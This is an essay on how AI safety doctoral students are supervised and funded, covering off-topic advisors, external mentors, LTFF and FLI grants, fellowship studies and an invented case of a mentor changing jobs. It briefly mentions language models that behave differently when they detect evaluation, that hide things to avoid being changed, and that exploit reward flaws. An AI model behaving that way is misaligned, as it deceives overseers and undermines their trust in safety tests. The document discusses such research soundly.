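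In reply, the author said the scheme would fund students who chose supervisors interested in safety, such as Marcus Hutter or Jacob Steinhardt. That answers the objection but gives up much of the original claim, because the money would help a student join a suitable group but do little to protect one whose supervisor is indifferent. The author had also suggested avoiding friction with the wider AI field by picking students whose topics connected to the mainstream. Selecting students that way would itself push some of the research toward mainstream topics before they enrolled.

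The author thought interested students were among the best ways to interest a professor in a new topic, so students can influence their advisors too. The sceptical commenter thought money might still be very valuable because it frees time, for instance by paying for a shorter commute. Free time is a more modest benefit than intellectual freedom, but it is much easier to be confident about.

### Conceptual and experimental work

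The argument is most convincing for conceptual research, where there may be no experiment to run and no agreement on what a good answer looks like. It is weaker for experimental safety work, such as building a better lie detector for language models or showing that a safety test misses a kind of failure. Reviewers at machine learning conferences know how to assess these results, and the conferences accept such papers, so the student's aims and the reviewers' standards overlap a good deal.

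Benson-Tilsen and Collman would reply that this is the problem. Collman thought Krueger's lab had done much useful work but was highly unlikely to find new approaches to the core problems. He guessed that good answers to perhaps five or ten of the 213 research problems on one list, under 5%, might plausibly lead to real progress on those core problems. He expected the incentives to favour quick papers about a local pattern over slower investigation of what causes it. Benson-Tilsen compared most current research to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where one can see.

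Another commenter in the thread disagreed, arguing that the most useful research would probably come from someone who tried something simple, got an unexpected result and followed it up. This commenter also thought that researchers could, with effort, find ways to study questions that are now out of reach. Benson-Tilsen thought that experiments on language models would be much more relevant if the models were minds, and he did not think they were. Whether academic incentives harm experimental work depends largely on who is right. A student who agrees with the commenter has little reason to fear peer review, because it rewards the quick tests on real systems that the commenter favoured.

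Benson-Tilsen also set a standard that hardly anyone meets, inside or outside universities. Kidd asked why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment, did not pay and mentor promising young researchers itself. Benson-Tilsen said he did not speak for MIRI, but he thought its view was that roughly no existing research offers much hope, and that this was unlikely to change soon. He agreed, and someone who holds that view will find almost any institution disappointing.

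### Why an advisor in safety is no escape

This argument gives students no particular reason to prefer an advisor who works on safety. The academics Benson-Tilsen and Collman judged inadequate were on FLI's list because of their connection with AI existential safety. Collman put Krueger at or near the top of his own list of supervisors for exploratory work, but still thought the environment would be far from ideal because the student would be surrounded by people doing something else.

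An off-topic advisor might be the better choice for a conceptual student. Collman could see a stronger case for a PhD that offered both deep expertise in a relevant field and freedom from pressure to publish. He thought this combination was rare but more likely with professors outside machine learning, and he could more easily imagine a mathematics PhD being useful. Kidd suggested professors of category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, for some of the research MIRI cares about. Benson-Tilsen broadly agreed with Collman and added logic, philosophy of mind and possibly theoretical linguistics, though he thought such work would contribute only indirectly.

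External mentors might bend the research too. Academics told yams and colleagues that, like company safety teams and small nonprofits, they mainly needed people who could run experiments quickly and learn from them. But academics placed more value than the other two groups on people who link theory to experiment and develop original ideas. Small nonprofits had very little demand for such people, because most of them exist to pursue their founder's idea. A mentor at a small nonprofit could therefore push a student towards an existing agenda harder than an off-topic advisor would. Academics did have their own preference for work that connects today's models to older ideas about artificial intelligence.

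Benson-Tilsen later made a similar point in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. He wrote that the most important problems tend to be hard for others to recognise, so people who work on them get less funding, fewer research positions, less mentoring and fewer collaborators. He did not limit this to universities. He suggested also doing some work that others recognise more easily, which a doctoral student could do by having one publishable project and one exploratory one. But he warned people to notice when they hope an idea is good because it might bring them recognition or funding.

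### Money without mentors

Kidd's main reply was that freedom is not enough. He said that even with far more money to give away, he was not sure he would offer young researchers stipends for one to three years with no questions asked. They might lack mentoring, useful feedback on their ideas, support and, if their work needed it, access to the most advanced models. A PhD at least provides some of these.

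The mentor shortage is worst for the students the argument about incentives applies to most strongly. Kidd said that agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an intelligent agent is and how it reasons, seemed particularly short of good mentors. In January 2026 he still saw a shortage of people to guide research, and told 80,000 Hours in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) that research management was a substantial bottleneck because it requires some knowledge of safety research, management experience and skill with people. If their advisor is unhelpful, students doing experimental work can apply to MATS or a company fellowship, but those doing conceptual work have fewer options.

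Kidd did fund exploratory work outside the PhD. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he explained that the programme supported a wide range of speculative research that existing institutions neglected. He also said he would consider funding a revival of Refine, an earlier programme to help people develop new approaches to alignment. Benson-Tilsen liked the idea but thought conceptual work needed about ten times as long to get going. Collman agreed that Refine had been too short, but warned that a much longer programme would be demanding to run.

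They also had to decide how to judge the results. Collman expected even a well-run programme to produce few truly new directions, and thought most successes would be variations on existing ideas. Benson-Tilsen proposed asking established alignment thinkers whether participants were on their way to promising directions of their own. Participants would then have to please a smaller group of judges instead of professors and peer reviewers.

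## The case for supervisors who work on safety themselves

A student with an off-topic advisor and an outside mentor depends on the advisor for the degree and on the mentor for knowledge of the subject, and the two may never speak to each other. Some people in the field would rather have one person do both jobs. Funders can help by paying for professors who run safety groups, so that more doctoral students work under someone who knows the subject. They can also pay for training programmes outside universities, such as MATS.

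### The grant to Krueger's group

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)'s *May 2021* (2021), a report on 27 grants, includes Adam Gleave's explanation of why he wanted to fund professors. One grant gave David Krueger, who had just become a professor at Cambridge, up to $200,000 to pay PhD students and buy computing power. Gleave expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) to support Krueger too, and the two funders agreed that the first $120,000 of any SFF money for him would go back to the LTFF. The LTFF might therefore have paid as little as $80,000.

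At the time, Gleave thought Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley was the only academic lab with a critical mass of people in technical AI safety. He wrote that many PhD students elsewhere "end up in labs focused on unrelated topics". He had been telling applicants to accept this if the programme was good, and he stood by that advice, but he hoped new safety groups would make the compromise unnecessary.

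He also estimated that graduates of a safety group save six months to a year that others spend, after the PhD, reading the safety literature and forming their own views. This is one grantmaker's guess, and he gave no data for it. Gleave was also comparing safety groups with other labs in general, where many students do no safety research. A student who already works on safety with an outside mentor has to read much of the same literature during the degree, so a safety group would probably save that student less time.

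To test the estimate, someone would have to follow graduates of both kinds of lab and record how long each took to produce useful safety research. Even then, students who choose a safety group probably know more about the subject before they start, which would make the group look more effective than it is.

The effective altruism movement had influenced a large fraction of the people working on AI safety. Gleave thought a university group could recruit students from outside it and change the minds of senior academics, which might be the group's largest benefit but also one of the least certain. He did not want to fund every such group, because he thought most of the best academic AI research came from about twenty universities and that a lab elsewhere would attract weaker applicants and have less influence. Cambridge met his standard, but he would have been more excited about a group at Stanford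 or MIT.

The money also solved some practical problems. Krueger got his job offer after many funding deadlines had passed, and few scholarships in Britain were open to international students. His new lab had about two GPUs per student. A student there told Gleave that the shortage limited the experiments people could run and wasted their time.

The main risk, according to Gleave, was that Krueger might spend the unrestricted grant on a student the fund would have turned down. Gleave accepted this because Krueger had a strong incentive to choose well and needed to make quick offers to students who were considering other places. Gleave also thought mentors might soon stop being scarce, which would make the group matter less. More senior safety researchers were graduating and looking for faculty jobs, and growth in the number of PhD candidates seemed to be slowing. Even so, he thought the short-term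 benefits alone were just enough to justify the grant.

The shortage does not seem to have ended. Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, reported that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. In the same article, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, said that academia was "not hurting for students".

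### Why research topics stick

Gleave gave a better argument for safety groups when he explained two other grants in the same report. One gave an anonymous Oxford student $41,869 for the third and fourth years of a PhD in machine learning. The student had worked on causal inference (working out from data what causes what) and was joint first author of a *Science* paper on government measures against COVID-19. Gleave found this record impressive but did not think any of the work was aimed directly at improving the long-term future. He estimated a roughly 25% chance that the student would not move to more relevant topics within three years, and said he would regret the grant if that happened. He wrote that research directions can be "sticky", partly because teams tend to hire people who have already done similar work.

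If students tend to stay with the topics they start on, Gleave's advice to begin with other people's ideas in return for close feedback is a problem in a lab that works on something else. It takes students away from safety, and they later have to change direction with less help. In a safety group, they get the best feedback on the subject they came to study. This is a stronger reason to want one person as both advisor and safety mentor than the time-saving estimate, because it applies even to students who read the safety literature on their own.

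The same worry came up with Amon Elders, who received $250,000, more than Krueger's whole group, for a PhD he planned to do with Michael Osborne. Gleave liked the match because Osborne was an expert in Bayesian machine learning, which represents uncertainty as probabilities and suited Elders's interest in how models cope with unfamiliar data. Osborne also already supervised a student with similar broad aims.

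Gleave often hesitated to fund individual doctorates. Most strong candidates can find money elsewhere, so a disproportionate number of those who apply to a safety funder have been rejected by others. Elders was an exception because, as a non-UK citizen after Brexit, he was ineligible for most other funding. This is less of a problem when a funder backs a professor, who can choose from everyone who applies to the group.

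### What became of the Cambridge group

David Krueger's group had seven PhD students in January 2023 (Trazzi, 2023, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions*). Krueger told Trazzi that he had not set it up to follow an agenda. He looked for talented people who understood machine learning, cared about the problem and would be good to work with, and wanted to put them together and "just see what happens". If his account is accurate, his students had much of the freedom that critics of academic incentives doubt a professor will allow. His stated interests at Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning lab ranged from how AI systems exploit flaws in their reward signals to how to prevent the deployment of harmful ones, so a student could change topic several times without leaving his area.

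Krueger left Cambridge in 2024 after about three years. He announced the move at *Current Issues in AI Safety*, a panel that Gleave moderated. He is now an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, according to *David Krueger*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that gave him a chair in 2025. He has also been a research director at the UK AI Security Institute.

Gleave did not list the professor's departure among the risks. A student who joined the group in 2022 or 2023 would have been partway through a PhD when the professor left. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, a doctoral student at Cambridge, still described himself in January 2026 as working on AI safety with Krueger and Rich Turner, a machine learning professor there. Outsiders can't tell how the three divide the work. But a student who stays behind when a safety supervisor moves may end up with a local professor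 for the formal duties and a safety expert far away, which is close to the arrangement that a safety group is meant to replace.

David Scott Krueger is on leave from the University of Montreal for 2026 and is not taking new students. His profile at Mila, the Montreal AI institute where he is based, lists one current doctoral student. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence and argues that most current safety work probably won't be enough if alignment turns out to be hard. He told Trazzi in 2023 that he did not expect technical work alone to make advanced AI safe enough. His is only one career, but it suggests a weakness in relying on committed safety researchers as supervisors. Someone who cares mainly about the risk has good reason to leave the university when other work seems more urgent, while a statistics professor without that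 worry may stay for thirty years.

The group also helped people who were not enrolled in it. Alan Chan made his LTFF-funded visit there, and Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford student, interned with the group. Students whose own advisors did not work on safety could get guidance through a visit like Chan's, so funding a safety professor can also increase the supply of external mentors.

### How many places there are

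Each new professor adds only a handful of places. The *AI Safety and Alignment* page of a newer group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany lists four PhD students. The group's leader, Maksym Andriushchenko, finished his doctorate in 2024 with support from an Open Philanthropy fellowship. Zhijing Jin, whom the Future of Life Institute also funded, is now an assistant professor at Toronto. Student fellowships can therefore produce supervisors, but a student who starts a PhD this autumn is unlikely to supervise anyone before the early 2030s.

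FLI has tried to discourage one way universities lose such people. Its fellows must agree to donate half their pay to charity if, within two years of finishing, they join a company that is racing to build human-level AI and not pushing for strong binding regulation. FLI puts Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in this category. It introduced the rule to avoid financial conflicts of interest, and the rule does not guarantee more professors, because fellows can also comply by joining a nonprofit.

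Existing professors can move into AI safety faster than new ones can train. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for advisors had pushed some researchers in natural language processing towards mechanistic interpretability. "Students need advisors," they wrote. "Funders need grant recipients." A professor who changes topic for those reasons may still be a good supervisor, but starts out knowing little more about safety than the students do.

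Even an expert professor cannot provide everything a mentor at an AI company might. Training one of the most advanced models in 2025 took more than 100,000 graphics processors, and Gleave told Transformer that academic computer science is not set up to support work at that scale. This matters most for students who need to study how such models are trained, and very little for those doing theory or experiments on small models.

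### Mentored training without a degree

The LTFF gave Mukobi $40,680 towards nine months of his master's degree in computer science at Stanford, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' report on the fund's grants from May 2023 to March 2024. Some fund managers doubted his proposed research and were unsure how valuable master's degrees were. They decided whether to fund him by comparing him with graduates of MATS, a mentored programme, who were close to the fund's cut-off.

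They judged that Mukobi was better than the typical MATS graduate at finding strategic directions and motivating himself. They also thought a master's student faced lower risks and less personal strain than an independent researcher, because universities tend to provide more social support and better safeguards for mental health. The degree would help if he wanted to do a PhD or work in policy. But he might get less mentoring relevant to alignment than people on MATS extension grants, which pay participants to continue their research after the main programme.

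This comparison is limited evidence about doctorates. The managers thought the protection was stronger for master's students than for PhD students. They were also comparing a degree with independent research after MATS, without the programme's structure. Much of their decision was about Mukobi himself. He later reported that the grant had let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs. He produced several publications, finished in March instead of June and did not need all the money. Four of the six PhD programmes he applied to accepted him, and he would again need an advisor in any of them.

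In 2021, Gleave explained that he set a high bar for funding long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He was more positive about Adam Shimi, who received $60,000 for a year of alignment research. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher then at MIRI, was mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week. Shimi also had a PhD in distributed computing, so Gleave thought he could make progress with little oversight. By this reasoning, it is better to do mentored work outside a university after a PhD, even one in another field, than instead of one.

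The short length of these programmes is a problem for people without that background. A few months is enough to finish one project, so a mentor has good reason to hand over a question that is already well defined. Participants then get less practice at choosing a problem, finding out after a year that it was a bad choice, and choosing again. They also leave without a degree to show employers who have not heard of the programme.

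Training inside a small community has other drawbacks. Transformer reports that natural language processing researchers are frustrated with recent trainees in mechanistic interpretability, who they say pay too little attention to mainstream venues and so tend to rediscover existing methods. An advisor in language processing with no interest in safety would be well placed to prevent that. Personal connections also help people get into the community. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for his team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. This puts students at universities far from London or San Francisco at a disadvantage.

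The two routes also draw on some of the same people. MATS's profile *David Krueger* lists him as a mentor, so funding more places on both routes may increase competition for these researchers' time.

### The pause in FLI's fellowships

Students who want to bring their own funding to a safety group have one fewer option this year. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says in *Fellowships* that it has paused applications in autumn 2026 to reflect on the programme and reassess its direction. The pause covers its doctoral fellowships in technical safety and in US-China AI governance, and its postdoctoral fellowships. FLI says it has no timeline to share and advises applicants to plan accordingly.

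The funder gave no more specific reason for the pause. In its announcement it praised the fellows' research and did not mention their supervision, so the pause is not evidence for or against off-topic advisors. The last deadline for doctoral applicants was 21 November 2025, so a student applying this autumn for a place in 2027 will need money from the university, the advisor or another funder. Coefficient Giving's career grants are still an option, as is the Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship for students whose topic fits. Without such a grant, a student may have to take whichever research assistantship is available, and few of those are with professors who work on safety.

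When EA Funds launched a new fund for work on transformative AI, it argued that the field has many fellowships, courses and research programmes for developing people but too few organisations to employ them. New nonprofits could provide jobs for graduates and, eventually, more external mentors, but they would not add professors who can supervise a PhD.

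## Who is answerable for the student's progress

A student who works on a professor's grant answers mostly to that professor. When a funder, an off-topic advisor and an external mentor share supervision, each can assume that another is monitoring the student's progress. Only the advisor has a formal duty to judge whether the research is going well, but the advisor may understand it less than the other two do.

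### What the university requires

Universities do not rely on the advisor alone to judge a student's progress. At Oxford, supervisors report on each student's progress every term, and students can add their own account. Students must also pass two assessments before they submit a thesis: transfer of status, usually early in the second year, and confirmation of status, usually in the third. Assessors other than the supervisor normally carry out both. At Berkeley, which has had more Buterin fellows than any other university, students who have advanced to candidacy (roughly, those who have passed their qualifying exam and are writing the dissertation) must meet at least two members of their dissertation committee every year. Students with outside funding go through the same reviews as everyone else.

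These reviews are a better check on the student than on the advisor. The assessors ask whether the student has made enough progress, and they only learn that the advisor has been absent if the student tells them. A student who will need a recommendation letter from that advisor may keep quiet. Assessors who do find a problem can ask for a new research plan, bring the next review forward, recommend a second supervisor or, in the worst case, end the student's candidacy.

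A researcher from a nonprofit or company can sometimes formally co-supervise a student, but universities commonly require one of their own academics to supervise too and to remain responsible for the paperwork and the final decision. Students can also change advisors if another professor agrees to take them on. In a department where nobody works on AI safety, the new advisor will probably be off-topic too.

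The table compares the parties, using FLI as the funder because its terms are the most detailed.

| Party | Duty | How often they see the work | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Supervise the student and report on progress | As often as the advisor chooses | Change the plan, bring in a co-advisor, withhold approval |
| Co-advisor | Share the advisor's duties | Depends on how the two divide the work | Much the same, and alert the department if the advisor is absent |
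| Committee or assessors | Judge whether progress is adequate | About once a year | Require a new plan or an earlier review |
| FLI | Pay the fellow while they remain eligible | One page each summer | Stop the money |
| External mentor | Usually nothing in writing | Often weekly, while the arrangement lasts | Advise the student |

The person who sees the most of the research is the one with no duties and no power.

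### What FLI asks of the advisor and the fellow

*FLI AI Safety Grants*, from the grant-search service Granted AI, reproduces FLI's full eligibility terms for the round that closed in November 2025. To be funded, a student must have been accepted to a PhD programme, work on AI existential safety, and have an advisor who can confirm to FLI that they will support that work.

A student with several advisors needs a confirmation from each of them. FLI makes an exception for first-year students, who only have to supply what it calls an "existence proof". In some American departments, new students rotate between research groups for their first year before choosing an advisor, and FLI accepts a confirmation from one of the professors. If a fellow later changes advisor, the new advisor has to confirm too, or the fellowship ends.

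The confirmation protects the student's topic, because a professor who has given one can't easily tell the student a year later to drop safety research for the lab's main project. But supporting research is a much weaker commitment than guiding it. FLI's terms do not require the professor to know anything about AI safety, to meet the student a set number of times or to report to FLI afterwards. A nominal advisor could honestly give the confirmation and keep to it for five years without guiding the student. Critics who think professors agree too readily, to get a student for free, doubt even the promise of support.

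A co-advisor is one of the best protections against a neglectful advisor, but under the rule about several advisors, each one a fellow adds is another person whose refusal could cost the fellow the funding. For example, a professor who is happy to help with the statistics may hesitate to vouch for research on human extinction.

FLI expects fellows to attend annual workshops and other events with researchers in the field, and to submit a progress report of about one page each summer. It uses the report to confirm that they are still eligible. A student whose safety project did not work that year is still enrolled, on topic and supported by their advisor, so nothing in the terms would put their funding at risk. This helps students doing risky research, but it also means FLI is unlikely to learn from the report that a student is stuck.

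FLI does most of its checking before it makes an award. Applicants write a research statement of up to three pages, with a technical specification of the work and an argument that it would reduce existential risk. Up to three referees send letters and fill in a short questionnaire about the applicant, and FLI interviews shortlisted applicants. Current PhD students must also explain why their existing funding does not allow them to do this research. Those who win a fellowship depend on FLI for their topic as well as their stipend, because losing it would probably mean going back to whatever their advisor's grants pay for.

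Other funders also focus on the research topic. According to Granted AI, the Cooperative AI Foundation pays its fellows for up to three years, as long as they keep working on cooperative AI. It also offers them chances to work with its researchers and advisors. These people could notice when a project is in trouble, but the foundation does not make them responsible for it.

### Whether anyone writes down the mentor's duties

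FLI has asked for a firmer commitment from postdocs' mentors than from PhD students' advisors. According to Harvard FAS's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*, applicants must name a mentor, typically a professor at the host university, who commits in writing to mentor and support them in their AI existential safety research. PhD advisors only have to confirm their support. FLI may have assumed that universities already require doctoral advisors to supervise their students, while postdocs have no such guarantee. That assumption is reasonable for most advisors, but it fails for students whose advisors supervise them in name only.

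Even the postdoctoral rule applies to someone at the host institution. Usually no document sets out the responsibilities of a researcher elsewhere who talks to a PhD student every week. Mentored programmes come closest to making an outside mentor answerable, since they match each participant with a named mentor and have staff who can step in if the mentor disappears. But the duties they publish, such as OpenAI's requirement to produce a finished piece of work, fall mostly on the participant, and the formal match ends with the programme.

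A student can make up some of the difference by emailing the mentor to record how often the two will talk, how long the mentor expects to continue, how much notice the mentor will give before stopping, and who else could take over. No one could enforce this, but it would make the mentor think about a replacement before one is needed. Copying in the advisor would also give the two people responsible for different halves of the work each other's addresses.

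### An invented case: the mentor changes jobs

The following case is invented. A third-year student at an American university has a five-year fellowship on FLI's terms. Her advisor works on computer graphics and says she does little more than sign forms. Her mentor, who works at a nonprofit, calls her every Thursday. The student and mentor are testing whether language models behave better when they can detect that they are being evaluated. In early October, the mentor takes a job at an AI company. The calls drop to every two weeks and stop before Christmas. In January, the student finds that the effect she has been measuring disappears when she rewords the prompts.

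Until then, only the student and the mentor know that anything has changed. The mentor has never met the advisor and has no reason to write to him. The advisor approves a trip to a conference in November without asking about the project. Through the spring, the student runs the same experiment on more models, as people tend to do when no one suggests something else.

Her committee meets in May. Two professors listen to her talk for half an hour, the first time anyone with authority over her degree has heard about the project since the mentor left seven months earlier. If one of them asks who is advising her on the design, they will probably find out what has happened. If not, they may well let her pass, because a disappointing result in the third year is normal. In July, she sends FLI a page truthfully reporting that she is still studying whether safety tests can be trusted. FLI goes on paying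 her, and the next scheduled review is the following May.

The committee could tell the student to find a second supervisor or choose a narrower question. FLI could introduce her to someone at its next workshop, though it has no stated duty to do so, and its only formal power is to stop her funding, which would make things worse. The mentor could suggest a former colleague to replace him, which would take ten minutes and might help more than any of the other options. The student could ask him for that in October. She is the only person who could act at once, but she also has reasons to wait, since he may have promised to get back in touch once he has settled into his new job.

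Now suppose the department had appointed a co-advisor, a professor of language processing who sees her every two weeks. He hears about the mentor's new job by the end of October. In January, he can see that the wording of the prompts is driving the result, and he suggests either a paper on how fragile such tests are or a different project. He doesn't know which safety question matters most, so he asks the nonprofit who could advise her. If the graphics professor doesn't reply to any of this, the co-advisor has the standing to raise it with the department. The student loses a few weeks instead of seven months or more, which would be over a tenth of her five years of funding.

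It would also have helped if the mentor himself had been the formal co-advisor. He would then have had to tell the university that he was changing jobs, and the department would have had to decide what to do about the vacancy. His new employer might still have prevented him from advising the student, but the department would have known.

Naming a co-advisor does little by itself. A co-advisor the student added to satisfy a rule can be as nominal as the first advisor, and two supervisors can each leave the supervising to the other. Co-advisors also change universities, as David Krueger's students at Cambridge found. An engaged off-topic advisor would have served this student almost as well as the professor of language processing did. A statistician who met her every week would have known about the mentor by mid-October and seen the problem with the prompts in January, though he might have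 had more trouble finding a replacement. The student needs someone with a formal duty to her who hears about the research often enough to notice when it stops.

### The pledge about jobs at AI companies

The mentor's move could also affect what the student does after her PhD. Under the Future of Life Institute's pledge, fellows who join a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI within two years of finishing give half their pay to charity. The institute also has fellows confirm that they know it considers such a move, even to a safety team, "a net negative for humanity".

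The fellow pledges to donate half of their gross monthly pay, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity that they and FLI agree on. The pledge applies to jobs started within two years, but it sets no end date for the donations. Read literally, a fellow who started after 23 months would have to donate for as long as they stayed in the job, while one who started after 25 months would owe nothing. The pledge also includes no penalty for breaking it.

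The pledge covers jobs after the fellowship and does not mention advice, co-authorship or internships during the PhD, so a fellow can have a mentor at one of these companies. But it conflicts with the hiring that often follows. A company researcher who gives a student an hour a week for two years may hope to hire them, and the student may have sought out that researcher partly in the hope of being hired. A Buterin fellow can still take the job, but at half the pay, and a researcher who knows this may decide to mentor somebody else. The student in the invented case, whose mentor now works at an AI company, would have to decide whether to accept half the pay if he offered her a place on his team.

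There is still a good argument for the rule. A student who tests whether a company's models are safe, and hopes to work there, has a reason to judge them leniently. The pledge leaves fellows with less to gain from pleasing a mentor's employer. People who think company safety teams do some of the most useful work will see a drawback and little benefit, since the rule treats a job on such a team the same as any other. FLI's requirements for fellows deal much more with their next employer than with how their research is going.

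### Students on fellowships and research assistants

*Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients* (Kinoshita, Knight et al., 2020) is mainly about who finishes a doctorate without a job, but it argues that professors have more incentive to train and manage research assistants than students on external fellowships. Several studies have compared the two kinds of student, but none looked at AI safety fellows or compared students whose advisors shared their topic with students whose advisors did not.

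The result most often cited against fellowships comes from the biomedical sciences. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016), in *Training the scientific workforce*, combined surveys of American departments and their new PhDs. They used instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to isolate differences in funding unrelated to students' ability. They found that students supported mainly by research assistantships were more likely to take research-focused jobs in the United States than those on fellowships or traineeships (grants to a department to train a group of students). Kinoshita and colleagues put the gap with fellowship students at between 4.6 and 11 percentage points. This fits the idea that working on a professor's project teaches students how to be researchers, but the kind of job graduates take depends on what they want as well as on their training.

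A later study, *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021), found nearly the opposite. It used the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship, which pays for three years. The foundation publishes the names of both the winners and the runners-up, who get an honourable mention but no money and mostly go on to work as research or teaching assistants. The study matched winners and runners-up from 1995 to 2005 on field, type of university, gender, earlier publications and other characteristics. This left 3,678 students, about half of them winners, whom it followed from five years before the award to ten years after.

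Winning raised the chance of completing the PhD by 2.5 percentage points, and 82% of the runners-up finished. It raised the chance that the graduate's first job was a postdoc by 5.7 points, and that it was any academic research position by 4.3 points. Winning had no clear effect on whether the graduate went into research at all, which is the nearest equivalent to the outcome in the biomedical study. The winners also published somewhat more, and their papers were cited more often.

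The fellowship did not appear to lead advisors to neglect their students, but there isn't much sign that it brought them closer together either. Winners were about four percentage points more likely than runners-up to have published with their advisor at all. Graddy-Reed and colleagues also compared students of the same professor, using 885 students whose advisors had supervised both a winner and a runner-up. In this group the gap was about seven points, but winners did not write significantly more papers with their advisors, and the advisor's share of their output was no higher.

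A joint paper is a rough measure of supervision. In many laboratory fields the advisor's name customarily goes on the work, so it is weak evidence of how many drafts the advisor read. The researchers also surveyed students and advisors. Among 114 students who described their experience of the programme in their own words, about 63% were positive and 7% negative. One of the winners wrote that the department had not supported their proposal and that, without any contact among the award holders, the experience "felt isolating". One advisor called a student's fellowship a very productive chance to take their own research in a new direction, which is what a student with an off-topic advisor would hope for.

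The study doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the honour. Professors may give more time to a student chosen by the National Science Foundation, and a fellowship from a small safety charity may not impress a computer graphics professor as much. Graddy-Reed and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the biomedical ones because they studied a much wider range of fields and funding that begins early in the PhD.

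Kinoshita and colleagues studied people who graduated from 1977 to 2016, using the Survey of Earned Doctorates, a questionnaire that American universities give to nearly everyone who completes a PhD. They counted computer science as part of engineering. In engineering, 15.8% of those who had relied mainly on fellowships were looking for a job and had no prospects when they graduated, compared with 17.8% of research assistants and 23.7% of teaching assistants. In biology, fellowship holders did slightly worse than research assistants, at 16.4% and 15.7%. These are raw percentages, and stronger students tend to win fellowships, so the two-point advantage in engineering could easily be due to selection. The study also left out students on temporary visas, who were about a third of the graduates and are common in machine learning.

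### How far the findings carry over to machine learning

Some of the differences between these students and today's safety fellows probably don't matter much. For example, machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, and the main analysis by Graddy-Reed and colleagues counted only journal articles. But when they also counted conference papers, books and chapters, the winners still had about 0.7 more publications.

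The length of the funding is more of a problem. The National Science Foundation paid for three years, and in the group who shared advisors, winners took a little over five years after the award to finish. Most of them must have relied on other money for about two years, often presumably from the advisor, who therefore had a reason to keep them involved in the lab. FLI pays for five years and may extend that, so an advisor may never have to pay a Buterin fellow anything.

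The winners also applied before or early in graduate school, and could then choose a professor who did the kind of research they had proposed. Nothing in the study suggests that their advisors were off-topic. The finding that fellowships don't disrupt supervision therefore applies to students whose professors had an intellectual reason to pay attention to them, even without a financial one. An off-topic advisor may have neither reason to pay attention to a safety student with outside funding.

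Externally funded fellows are also unusual in computing. In one group of 27 departments, the Computing Research Association (CRA) counted about 2,745 research assistants and 231 fellows on full support from external funds. The fellows made up roughly one in eighteen of all the graduate students the departments supported. Many professors will have supervised few or no such students, and may not realise that a student who costs them nothing needs as much attention as the others.

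### When the advisor is the problem

Research assistants can have bad advisors too. A grant gives a professor a reason to check that the work for the grant is getting done, which isn't the same as looking after the student's thesis. A professor with fifteen students and four grants may leave a research assistant to a postdoc for years. If the student's results are useful to the lab, the professor may even prefer that the student not graduate too soon. Leaving is also hard because the professor pays the student's salary, so the student needs to find another professor who is willing to take them and has the money to do so.

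A fellow only needs to be willing to change advisors, because the money usually belongs to the student and FLI's terms explicitly allow a change as long as the new advisor confirms support for the research. *Reinventing postgraduate training in the plant sciences* recommends more grants paid directly to trainees, partly because trainees with their own funding can choose the best place to be mentored. That should give mentors a reason to improve, and having their own funding also makes it easier for trainees to take internships elsewhere. The paper presents these benefits as expected, not measured. It also assumes that trainees know which mentors are good, which is hard to find out before joining a lab.

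A safety student's ability to leave an advisor depends on whether another professor would take them. If only one professor in a department will confirm support for research on AI existential safety, the fellow is nearly as stuck as the research assistant. A large department like Berkeley's may have several such professors. Before accepting a place, an applicant can ask a second professor whether they would take over if the first arrangement failed. Agreeing to this is a small commitment for the professor, and a student who has such an agreement can be much more direct with the first advisor about what they need.

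## Who gives detailed feedback on the research

An advisor who has read nothing about AI safety can still find flaws in an experiment but may not know whether it was worth doing. An external mentor may be able to judge that immediately but never see the code. Students therefore tend to get detailed feedback from several people, each covering part of the work, and have to work out what nobody has covered.

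### Four kinds of feedback

The student who is building a detector for lies told by language models, with a statistics professor as advisor, first needs advice on which problem to choose. A model that gives false answers because it was told to play a dishonest character is easy to study, but safety researchers worry more about a model that hides something to avoid being changed. An external mentor can explain the difference in ten minutes and may know that another group has already tried the easy version. The professor would need weeks of reading to do the same, but she can judge whether one student could answer either question in a year.

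Her feedback is most useful on method. Suppose the model lies in one answer out of a hundred, and the detector catches 95% of the lies but also flags 5% of the honest answers. Out of 10,000 answers, it would flag 95 lies and 495 honest answers, so about five alarms in six would be false. A statistician would see this problem immediately, without knowing anything about AI safety, while a safety researcher excited about the 95% might miss it. If the thesis depended instead on reading the internal workings of a neural network, she would have less advice to give and the student would need more from the mentor.

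Most of a student's questions in a normal week are smaller. For example, a detector that worked on Monday may do no better than chance on Tuesday, perhaps because the new data file has its labels in the wrong order. The professor probably doesn't read code and the next call with the mentor isn't until Thursday, so the student asks a lab mate. Lab mates can find this kind of mistake without any interest in AI safety, but they need to work with similar tools. In a group that mostly proves theorems, there may be nobody who knows how to run a large language model across several GPUs.

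Some safety groups pay for engineering help. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley $48,000 for two research engineers, Cody Wild and Steven Wang, who helped its researchers run experiments. Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, thought it would be very unfortunate if good alignment researchers had to spend much of their time on engineering. He also warned that a bad engineer can be worse than none, though he worried less about engineers who work mostly on their own. A safety student in a statistics department has no such help unless the lab already employs an engineer.

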